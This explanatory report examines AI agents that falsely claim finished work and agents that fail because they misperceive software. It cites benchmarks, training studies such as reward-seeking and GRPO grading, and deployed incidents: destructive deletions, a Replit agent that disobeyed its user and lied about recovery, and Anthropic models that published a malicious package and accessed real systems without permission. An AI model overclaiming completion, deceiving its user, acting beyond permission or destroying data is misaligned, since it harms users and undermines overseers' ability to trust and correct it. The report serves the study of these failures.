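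The signals covered movement and reach but not whether the task was complete, so the agents still had to judge that from the images. The researchers give two possible reasons why an agent would report success after making no progress. It may have misjudged the state of the home, or it may use "success" as a default way to end a task, whatever it has seen. The researchers cannot tell which from their data on the agents' behaviour.

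## Is a false report a misperception or a misstatement?

As with the household agents in VIGIL, a software agent's false report does not show what the agent believed. Suppose a user asks an agent to review 200 files, and the agent opens 150 and reports that it has read them all. It may have misjudged its progress, perhaps by mistaking a cut-off file list for the complete one. It may have written what a finished review normally says without checking. Or it may have had evidence that 50 files were unread and reported a complete review anyway, in which case its believed state was accurate and only its report was false.

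| Explanation | What the record might show | What should correct the report |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misjudged the evidence | Earlier steps treat the unread files as read | Clearer evidence, such as a complete file list |
| The agent never checked | No step compares the files opened with the files requested | A required comparison before reporting |
| The agent had contrary evidence and reported success anyway | The agent's reasoning acknowledges the gap | A change in what the agent expects to earn a reward |

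The last column gives the better test, because records often don't show what an agent noticed. If false reports become more common when honest ones are penalized, while the evidence stays the same, misperception cannot explain the increase.

### Claims to have read every file

OverclaimBench, introduced in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compares agents' reports with the record of their tool calls. Its five tasks are a security audit of a billing service, a review of infrastructure code, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and a planning brief based on 519 documents. Each task contains one to four planted defects. Eight commercial models ran in their developers' own command-line programs, and four open models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the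 three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The researchers asked the agents to describe the scope of their review, and did not break any tools or pressure the agents.

The researchers counted a file as touched if even one line unique to it appeared in a tool's output. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs (67.9%). A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each agent's deliverable with the list of files the agent had touched. In 409 of the incomplete runs (52.8%), the agent falsely claimed a complete review. In another 213 (27.5%), it did not mention the unread files, and in the remaining 152 (19.6%), it disclosed them. The researchers call the first two groups, which make up 80.4% of incomplete runs, misleading. The rate of misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

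In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but told the user that it had read all 240 in full. Other misleading reports contained no false sentences. In the release check, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it did not mention that it had never opened 85 of them.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. The false claim did not itself cause the misses. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the relevant lines had appeared in their tool output and only 1.8% when they had not. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their users at least knew that defects might remain.

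These rates apply to long, tedious reviews; simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The researchers refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

### Why this is not a sensor error

In these reviews, the information had usually reached the agent intact. The record of which files it had opened was in its context window when it wrote the report. In a sensor error, by contrast, information fails to arrive or arrives distorted.

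Delegation is an exception, because an agent that sees only its subagents' final results may unknowingly repeat a false claim. OverclaimBench therefore tested six Claude and GPT models with delegation prohibited. The agents left files unread in 342 of 600 runs, and 80.7% of the reports from those runs were misleading, so delegation cannot be the main cause. When delegation was required, only 195 of 600 reviews were incomplete, but 93.8% of these were misleading.

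A harness can also lose part of the record when it condenses a long conversation, as in the Codex case. Such a loss is unlikely to explain false reports in the security audit, because the files totaled about 17,000 tokens (the units of text that models process), at most 3.5% of what any of the commercial models can take in at once. In one such audit, Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of the 100 files, claimed to have read the full source and missed all four defects.

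*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* reports that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Losing count could also lead an agent to make a false claim, but this would be more likely after missing three files than after missing 200. The similar rates therefore suggest that many of the agents either did not consult the record or disregarded it. The benchmark cannot separate these two explanations, and its definition of overclaiming deliberately excludes intent.

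### The case for plain error

Plain error is a more convincing explanation in everyday programming. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations between developers and coding agents. They selected cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim about its work and the agent conceded that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They compared each claim with the record of the agent's actions.

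Of the 339 claims the researchers could classify, 235 (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. Fewer misreported an observation or action (13.3%), gave a faulty technical explanation (12.4%) or credited work to the wrong source, object or version (8.3%), and some claims fell into more than one category. The sample included only errors that users noticed and agents admitted, so the percentages may not hold for false claims in general. To estimate how common such claims are, the researchers drew a separate random sample of 435 work reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37.2%).

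Many of the overstatements accompanied real work. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong copy of the project. Another added code to create missing database tables and assured the user that the tables would now exist, but the code ran a routine that discarded every database instruction because each one began with a comment. Nothing in either case suggests that the agent knew of the problem when it reported. Each agent inferred the final outcome from an intermediate step, much as an agent does when it takes "OK" as proof that it has sent a message. The agents' later admissions don't show that they knew earlier, either. In the database case, the agent found the fault only when it re-examined its routine after the user challenged it.

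The record of an agent's work often contained enough information to identify false claims in its report. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report from the random sample, the record of the work that preceded it, and guidance on common kinds of false claim. It flagged 87.0% of the claims that human annotators had judged unfaithful. When a short request to look for unfaithful claims replaced the guidance, it flagged 59.7%. The reporting agents may therefore have missed errors that they could have found by checking, but the results would look the same if they had known of the problems and not disclosed them.

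Agents can also misread the material itself. OverclaimBench gave a model a single defective proof to check. When the model approved the proof, its report restated the faulty step in corrected form and claimed that every step was justified, although that step was the only one without a justification. OverclaimBench suggests that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and described the version it expected. If so, the error is a misperception, like seeing a back arrow in an empty corner of the screen because interfaces usually have one there.

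### What developers measure

Anthropic and OpenAI now look for false completion reports in their tests. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models score "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. The two measures are not directly comparable.

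In an automated audit reported in its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But Anthropic also found it less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to say things it knew were false when it judged the harm to be low. False completion reports and instructed falsehoods may therefore have partly different causes.

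A model's results for one kind of report may not carry over to another. According to the blog Digital Applied (2026), the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 gives a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. But in OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed to have done a complete review in 73.6% of its incomplete runs.

OpenAI reports that in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure does not separate false completion reports from other misaligned behaviour.

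Audits may also misjudge how models behave in ordinary use if the models recognise that they are being tested. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a result for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the model's audit transcripts, Anthropic's analysis of its internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The post criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

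### Does training reward false reports?

During reinforcement learning, a grader, which is a program or another model, scores each attempt. If the grader does not check whether the agent's report is true, a false report can score as high as a true one.

*EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to deliver audio clips by an authorised route. In two recorded attempts, the agent first tried an unauthorised route, and the tool rejected the request. The agent apologised for the error in one attempt but claimed in the other that it had delivered the clips. Both times it later obtained permission and delivered them correctly. Both attempts earned the full reward because the grading program checked the final state and ignored the conversation.

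Equal rewards do not necessarily teach a model to make false claims. The training method in this case, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each reward *r* with the rest of the group. In its standard form, it calculates an advantage *A* for each attempt:

*A* = (*r* − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If all eight attempts in a group earn 1, none has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the comparison. All the recorded attempts in the audio task earned the full reward. But if six attempts earned 1 and two earned 0, the mean would be 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each successful attempt would have an advantage of about 0.58, even if it included a false report. Training would then reinforce the false statement along with the actions that earned the reward. Huang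 and colleagues did not measure whether this made their models less honest.

According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, OpenAI blamed this kind of reward for false reports by its o3 model, concluding that graders had rewarded attempts that merely looked successful. It responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. Guo and colleagues think OpenAI's measures against deception probably explain why GPT-5 did better than other models when a requested download did not exist. But the later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews. Those reviews were tedious but possible, so training on impossible tasks may not have prepared the models for them.

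The clearest evidence that reward can affect honesty comes from an experiment that changed a model's beliefs about its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set said the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

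With a version of o3 from late in reinforcement learning, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards completion broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. With an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. Both copies received the same task, so missing or distorted evidence about it cannot explain the gap. However, the models had received no safety training, and breaking a promise is different from reporting unfinished work as finished.

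Training could also produce false reports without any intention to mislead. If the training tasks are easy enough that a model always does the work it reports, the rewards cannot distinguish learning to do the work from learning to say it is done. The difference would appear only when the work became long or tedious. OverclaimBench offers this as a possible explanation of its results but does not test it.

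### What transcripts leave open about intent

A transcript can show that an agent received evidence contradicting its report. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark that puts agents under pressure, describes a Gemini 3.1 Pro agent that exhausted its query quota while cleaning up a mailbox. The agent deleted nothing but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. In one coding task from *DecepEval* (2026), the prompt warned that honestly reporting unmodified code would bring an immediate penalty. The paper describes agents that recognised the true state of their work and still overstated what they had completed.

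Agents sometimes acknowledge in their written reasoning that a claim is false. In *Trilemma* (2026), a study of conflicts between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, 20 of 41 agents that made a false claim had first called it false in their reasoning. The claims were not completion reports, but they show that models can knowingly write something false. Other agents justified the claim to themselves. One first reasoned that calling its user "strong" for a task would contradict the evidence, but later concluded that saying so was "not a lie".

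If the reasoning does not mention the contrary evidence, the agent may have overlooked it or used it without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues did not rely on written reasoning to measure reward-seeking, because a model can act on beliefs it never states and its reasoning often does not match its final action. Telling these two cases apart may be harder with newer models, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

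Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) uses 1,500 runs of a Qwen3-14B agent, half honest and half deceptive, to test whether this activity before the decision predicts whether the report will be honest. Successful prediction would not prove that the model knew its report was false, because the activity might reflect confusion or a habit of answering confidently. The experiment therefore also alters the activity and measures how often deceptive runs become honest. If the agent then reports the failure without new information, missing evidence cannot have caused the original false report, though the agent may still have overlooked evidence it had.

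## How large a share of agent failures comes from misperception?

It is often hard to tell whether misperception caused a particular failed run, and studies that sort failures by cause report very different shares. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent had misread the screen in 73.1% of its failures on OSWorld, a benchmark of mostly short desktop tasks. On the same benchmark, human annotators for *CUADebug*, a project on diagnosing failed runs, traced 19.6% of failures to perception. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has no category for perception failures.

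| Study | Failures studied | Labels per failure | Misread the screen | Grounding errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini on OSWorld | Several allowed | 73.1% | 27.5% |
| *CUADebug* | 184 runs by three older models on OSWorld | Earliest cause only | 19.6% | 13.6% |
| Dong and colleagues | 122 runs on five benchmarks | Earliest cause only | No category | 7.4% |

The models and tasks differ, but much of the gap comes from how the researchers assigned the labels.

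### Tracing a failure to its first mistake

In one case from *CUADebug*, a user asks an agent to make a presentation's barely visible slide numbers red. Each number is tiny text inside a larger placeholder. At step 2 the agent tries to select the text, but its single click selects the surrounding frame. The agent carries on formatting and reports success, but the slide numbers stay faint grey.

To find the root error, the annotators first confirmed what was wrong at the end of the run, then worked backwards to the earliest step that introduced a new mistake. At each suspect step, they compared the agent's stated intention with the screenshots before and after its action. The first mismatch was at step 2, which they labelled a grounding and interaction error because it was clear what the agent intended to select.

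The same run would get a different label under other rules. Someone who looked only at the final message would call it a false success. It would be a "belief failure" under BreakingWeb's rules, because the agent declared the task finished without the required change. It could also count as missed feedback, since the agent could have noticed the selected frame before formatting. If the agent had never realised that the text and the frame were separate objects, the root cause would be a perception error.

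An agent can still fail after its root error is corrected. The researchers restarted failed Claude 4.5 Sonnet runs one step before the root error and gave the agent a diagnosis and lessons from earlier failures. The agent avoided the root error in 68 reruns but made a new critical error in 44 of them. It completed 29.9% of tasks, compared with 13.9% when it received only the history of the failed run. Either error could have caused the original run to fail, so attributing the whole failure to the root error overstates how much that error explains.

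Automatic diagnosis is still unreliable. On the Claude runs, the best debugger identified both the exact error type and step in fewer than 20% of cases. The share of failures that perception accounted for also varied by model, at 20% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 28% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 10% for Qwen 3.5, although the last two figures come from about 30 runs each.

### When the failure verdict is wrong

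Some runs that a benchmark records as failures are not the agent's fault. Dong and colleagues audited 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, reviewed every run with its screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including every run the models disagreed on.

Of the 150 failure verdicts, 23 were wrong (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 cases the agent had done the task but the scoring program rejected the result, and in 7 the task was broken. One OSWorld task, for example, asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. The error rate varied by benchmark, from none of 24 verdicts on WorkArena, which checks records in a business application, to 5 of 23 on WebArena. These benchmark rates are rough because each benchmark had so few runs. The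 audit covered only recorded failures, so it does not show how many recorded successes were wrong.

*VeriCUA* (2026) introduces a verifier that explores the software to check an agent's work. In a check that was not limited to failures, the verifier contradicted the benchmark's label on 81 of 814 runs. Some of these contradictions are probably the verifier's own mistakes, since on two other sets of runs, about 8% of the failures it confirmed after exploring did not match the reference labels.

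Dong and colleagues removed the wrong verdicts and five unclear cases, which left 122 genuine agent failures. Verification and feedback errors accounted for 39.3% of these, planning errors for 35.2%, and execution and grounding errors for 13.9%. The remaining failures were ambiguous or fitted none of these groups. The most common single error, at 29.5%, was repeating an action that changed nothing. In one run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page still showed "No Results".

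The share of these failures that comes from misperception depends on how the term is defined. Grounding errors account for 9 of the 122 failures. A broader definition, treating something false about the software as true, would also include cases where an agent fails to notice that its click did nothing. There are 36 of these, plus 4 missed or incorrect verifications and 5 plans built around nonexistent features, which brings the total to 54, or 44.3%. That total may be too high, because an agent can keep clicking even when it knows that the last click failed.

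The labels are also uncertain. The two language models agreed well on whether a verdict was right (kappa 0.71) but only moderately on the cause of a failure (kappa 0.41), where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Without the screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its verdicts and Claude changed 13, so text logs alone are a poor basis for diagnosing failures.

### What stored screenshots helped and worsened

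Choi and colleagues sorted failures into four modes. In a cognitive failure, the agent misunderstands the goal, the next step or its own progress. In a visual state misunderstanding, it misreads what is on the screen. In hidden operation blindness, it overlooks a command that is not yet visible, such as one inside a closed menu. In a grounding error, it picks the right target but misses it. A language-model judge could assign several modes to the same failure. The four OSWorld rates add up to about 250%, an average of about 2.5 labels per failure. The 73.1% is therefore the share of failures that included a misreading, which may not have been the decisive error.

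The cognitive category also includes assuming that a failed action succeeded. Some false beliefs about the software therefore fall outside the visual category.

The researchers then tested whether examples from earlier runs would help. At each step, the agent received relevant past actions with either full screenshots or images cropped to the area each action affected. The complete system also searched only among examples that matched the current subtask, and it supplied examples of recovery after an error.

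| Memory | Tasks completed | Cognitive failure | Misread screen | Hidden operation | Grounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 82.6% | 73.1% | 67.1% | 27.5% |
| Full screenshots | 20.4% | 75.0% | 69.6% | 78.8% | 36.1% |
| Cropped images | 25.8% | 72.4% | 68.3% | 60.3% | 32.1% |
| Complete system | 27.2% | 67.1% | 32.3% | 52.5% | 22.5% |

Full screenshots slightly reduced misreadings and cognitive failures but made the other two failure modes more common. The researchers think the extra images helped the agent recognise its situation but also distracted it with irrelevant details. When asked to add a transition to a slide, the agent used a full screenshot from a similar task to identify the right sidebar icon but clicked the wrong place. It clicked correctly when given a cropped image of the icon instead.

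The last two rows show why a label's frequency can be a poor guide to its importance. Moving from cropped images to the complete system cut the share of failures with a misreading from 68.3% to 32.3%, but the success rate rose by only 1.4 percentage points, or about four of the 316 tasks. Many of the misreadings either had not decided the outcome or had occurred alongside another error that was enough to make the run fail.

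The mix of errors also depends on the software. On WebForge, a web benchmark, the same model made grounding errors in 70.0% of failures but missed hidden operations in only 8.0%. Web pages have many small targets, while desktop programs keep more commands in menus. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), which tests agents on websites with changing first-person context, 90.2% of failures in the ordinary computer-use setting came from not matching the user's description or visual reference to a suitable item. In the online first-person setting, two of the four models failed more often by misjudging which target to pursue, for example by continuing with the old one after the request changed.

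### Longer tasks and later symptoms

In a long task, an early misreading has more time to turn into a planning error. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, contains 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the original OSWorld. In one workflow, the agent files an expense claim using a policy document, receipts, bank records and an earlier report, and must revise it when a new email arrives.

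The researchers say that agents lose track of constraints, miss information that arrives during the task, guess when they should ask the user, and skip verification, but seldom fail at basic clicking or coding. Every model spent less than 7% of its activity recovering from errors and repairing them.

Several of these failures still involve a mistaken belief about the state of the software. In a purchasing task, a new chat message changes the rules while the agent is reading another request, and the agent keeps following the old ones. Its later orders follow from outdated information, though they look like bad planning. In a hotel-booking task, a pop-up moves while the agent is deciding where to click, so the agent clicks where the close button used to be.

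Perceptual demands may also explain why some short tasks remain hard. Of the tasks expected to take people under 30 minutes, only 11.1% were easy for agents and 44.4% were hard. The researchers attribute this to tasks that need quick reactions or visual checking, such as closing a moving pop-up or inspecting an edited video.

*OSWorld 2.0* does not divide failures into percentages by cause. For each of ten kinds of challenge, the researchers recorded whether the agent handled it, failed because of it or never properly faced it. The last outcome matters because an agent that fails early may never reach the part of the task that would have tested its perception.

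The way an agent works also affects which errors it can make. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, file operations and other programmatic methods, compared with about 37% for Opus 4.7. In the purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row, while Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval in another application. A harness can also change how much an agent uses programmatic methods. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives its agent shell commands for inspecting files on OSWorld 2.0, whereas most official baselines work only through the graphical interface.

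### Have OSWorld 2.0 scores really quadrupled?

According to Epoch AI, the benchmark's binary accuracy counts a task only if every checkpoint passes, while its partial score is the average share of checkpoints that an agent satisfies. The best binary accuracy at the benchmark's June release was 20.6%, by Claude Opus 4.8, which had a partial score of 54.8%. In September, Anthropic announced a partial score of 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, whose binary accuracy was 41.7%. The improvement is large on either measure, but comparing 20.6% with 77.9% overstates it, because binary accuracy only doubled.

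Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists the conditions behind each score:

| Model | Partial score | Binary or strict score | Who ran it and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | Benchmark authors, official harness |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta, August release |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | Not listed | Google, August offline subset, best of three runs |
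| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not listed | OpenAI, August offline subset |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, August release with modified tasks and grading |

The August release changed both tasks and grading, so even scores on the same measure are not fully comparable. A copy of Anthropic's September results on Tabbit appears to give Opus 5 a partial score of 75.4%, up from 70.6% at the model's launch. If so, changes in the test or the setup raised the same model's score by nearly five points. Scores also depend on the step limit. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists a partial score for Opus 4.7 of 20.3% with 150 steps and 49.1% with 500, so many of its failures at the lower limit came from running out of steps.

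Changes to the harness can affect perception directly. R&D World notes that Anthropic's OSWorld figures at the Fable 5 launch reflected a repaired zoom tool and a higher output limit. Both changes could raise a score without any improvement in the model.

Steel.dev lists only Argon among the Gemini 4 models, and Steel.dev has no OSWorld 2.0 result for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Snorkel AI reports pass rates of 46.9% and 47.5% for those two models on Agents' Last Exam, a related benchmark of professional work. But graphical software is listed as the main tool for only 34% of that benchmark's public tasks, so these results are weak evidence of how well the models read screens.

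### How far to trust a single percentage

A percentage for misperception is meaningful only if the model, harness, tasks and labelling rule are also given. In both studies that assign one cause per failure, errors in planning, control or checking outnumber misread screens and missed targets. That ordering is more reliable than any exact share, but it comes largely from older models, and some of the errors labelled as planning or checking involve false beliefs about the software.

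Changing what an agent observes, while keeping the model and tasks the same, measures the effect of perception more directly than labeling failed runs. A label does not show whether the agent would have succeeded if it had seen the screen correctly. In the EntWorld tests, replacing screenshots with an interface tree raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's success rate by 16.5 percentage points, so the model failed at least 16.5% of the tasks with screenshots but completed them with the tree.

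## What has happened when deployed agents acted on a false picture?

Outside a benchmark, nobody can rerun a failed task with a better observation to see whether the agent would have succeeded. The evidence is usually a user's account, part of a log and the agent's own explanation, so the damage is easier to establish than the cause.

### A folder that did not exist

In July 2025 a product manager, Anuraag Gupta, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line programming agent. He published his account, *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, under the name anuraag2601. According to Slashdot, he asked the agent to move the files from his coding experiments into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". A news report in the AI Incident Database adds that he also wanted to rename the current folder. The agent correctly replied that it could not rename a folder it was working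 inside, and proposed creating the new folder and then moving the files. The database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* attributes the loss of files that followed to a failed command.

| What the agent did | What it apparently believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Ran a command to create the folder | The folder now existed | The command had failed |
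| Moved the files | They were in the new folder | The moves had overwritten all but one of them |
| Tried to move them back | The folder still held them | There was no such folder |

A move command can destroy files in this way if the destination folder does not exist. The command may treat the destination as a new name for the file. It then renames the first file "anuraag_xyz project", and each later file takes that name and replaces the one before it, even though each move can report success.

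According to the news site LatestLY, Gupta could not find the new folder on his desktop, and the original folder was empty. When he asked for his files back, the agent kept trying to move them out of the missing folder before it gave up, even though he had given it reason to doubt that the files were there.

The agent wrote in its final message that the folder command had "likely failed silently". That would make it an unsignalled failure, but the word "likely" suggests that the agent was guessing, and it may instead have misread or ignored an error. Either way, listing the parent folder would have revealed the problem before any file moved. The harness could also have blocked the moves unless the destination existed.

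### A deleted database and a false statement about recovery

Replit is a service where people build software by giving instructions to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, reported that the agent had deleted his live database (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database*, 2025).

The agent disobeyed Lemkin when it deleted the database. He had told it not to change any code without permission, and a report in the AI Incident Database quotes him as saying that he had done so 11 times in capital letters. The agent later acknowledged that it had acted without permission, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. These accounts do not establish whether it mistook the live database for a development copy.

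The agent then made a false claim about its environment. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent had said a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The engineer Jack Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin ran the rollback anyway and recovered his data. A user who believed the agent would not have tried, so the false claim could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either fabricated its answer or not known about the recovery options. Either is possible, and in both cases the agent could have avoided the error by looking for a stored version before saying that none existed.

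Lemkin also said that the agent had made up reports, unit test results and 4,000 users. He added that it had admitted lying on purpose, but a confession written afterwards, to a user who had accused it, is weak evidence of intent.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The separation helps whether an agent is disobedient or confused, because an agent that cannot reach the live database cannot delete it.

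### Commands that did something else

In 2026 several users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported that it had tried to delete one folder and erased much of a drive. In a post on the company's forum, *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a user describes asking the agent to move a project folder to another drive. The agent moved it, then tried to delete the old, now empty folder without being asked. Its command contained nested quotation marks, which Windows interpreted in a way that cut the folder's path down to `C:\`, the top of the main drive. The user lost about 200 gigabytes.

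That diagnosis is the user's, but a reply to another user's post, *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, supports it. The replier, apparently a Cursor employee, calls the scenario familiar and says that a path can collapse in this way when one Windows command program passes it to another. The `rmdir` command also bypasses the Recycle Bin.

In the first case, the agent identified the right folder but misjudged the path its command would pass to Windows. It needed to see that path, or to have a harness that blocked deletions outside the project. Reading the screen or the files more accurately would not have helped.

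A third post, *Agent wiped D*, shows that an accurate error message is not always enough to prevent damage. A user asked the agent to delete some downloaded files, and the first attempt failed because one of the programs was still running. The agent then tried a more forceful command, which the same kind of quoting fault directed at the whole D: drive. Only folders locked by running programs survived. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a user of Google's Antigravity, another programming agent, reported the loss of a C: drive on 21 July 2026, but the cause may have been different.

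### Models that took real systems for a simulation

An agent can also be wrong about its whole environment. Anthropic tests its models' security skills in exercises where they must find hidden information in a fictional company's systems. In several of these tests, the prompt said the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes how three models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) adds a fourth incident and revises the explanation of the first three. The models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public products.

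The models had good reason for their belief at first. The prompt gave them false information, and such exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic website proves little. In July, Anthropic therefore called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they had said. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and partly to recklessness.

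The three models that Anthropic studied in depth explained their surroundings differently. Anthropic replayed parts of each run with altered text to find out what would make them stop:

| Model | Its explanation | What stopped the original course of action in every replay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | A tool reply stating outright that the system was live and not a replica |
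| An internal research model | It was inside a sealed replica of the internet | A statement inserted into its own reasoning that the environment was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company was part of the exercise | A message from the operator prohibiting access |

Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model had noted early in its reasoning that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that the internet was simulated. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each tool reply in isolation, and they judged 79% of the replies to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

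The gap between 79% and 1% probably overstates the bias. The separate copies answered a direct question, while the original model often did not mention the issue. The copies also had not seen the earlier part of the run. A careful person who had been told that everything was simulated would discount some realistic details too.

The replays are stronger evidence that more than a misreading was involved. Anthropic added signs that the system was real just before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which the model said the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead with publishing in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. The model's own recent actions seemed to matter more. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the scope of the task, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the latest message,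 and 40% of the time if it had come three turns earlier.

The model's answers about possible harm also changed in ways that the evidence does not explain. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had settled on its plan, it acknowledged this in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero, even though it had seen more signs by then that the internet was real. It also admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when told that its answer was a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic's tools for interpreting the model's internal activity gave some hints of unspoken doubt, but Anthropic considers these hints inconclusive because one of the tools can produce made-up explanations.

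The internal research model began testing whether the internet was real after its assigned target had shut down. Some of the evidence was misleading, such as a reply that seemed to arrive too quickly for a real network. The model labelled 31% of the evidence as real, while a separate copy that saw each item alone labelled 66% as real. The model later recognised the name of a real company and stopped, which Anthropic's July account treated as an encouraging sign. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

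Anthropic got much better results by telling this model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then gave up in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Giving a model an explicit way to report a failed lookup has a similar benefit. The fourth incident shows the need for a way to quit. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task after accidentally making its target unreachable, but a fault in the harness blocked the command. It tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into an outside system that it took to be part of the exercise.

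Opus 4.7 usually recognised that its target was real but was often wrong about what it was allowed to do there. When Anthropic asked whether the company was real, the model said yes 89% of the time, but it also said 75% of the time that it had permission to access the company's system. It had inferred permission from a similar name and from being able to reach the site. Further evidence that the company was real did not change the model's behaviour, but a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which it engaged with the site from about 69% to 23%.

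In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took these actions only after writing that the environment was simulated. This was true, so the result may not show what they would do on the real internet.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet in an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, but in that case the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

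### What users and developers report

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked for less dramatic failures in 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI. They included cases in which an agent handled a task in a way the user did not expect, and excluded general complaints and simple lack of ability. A language model found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts.

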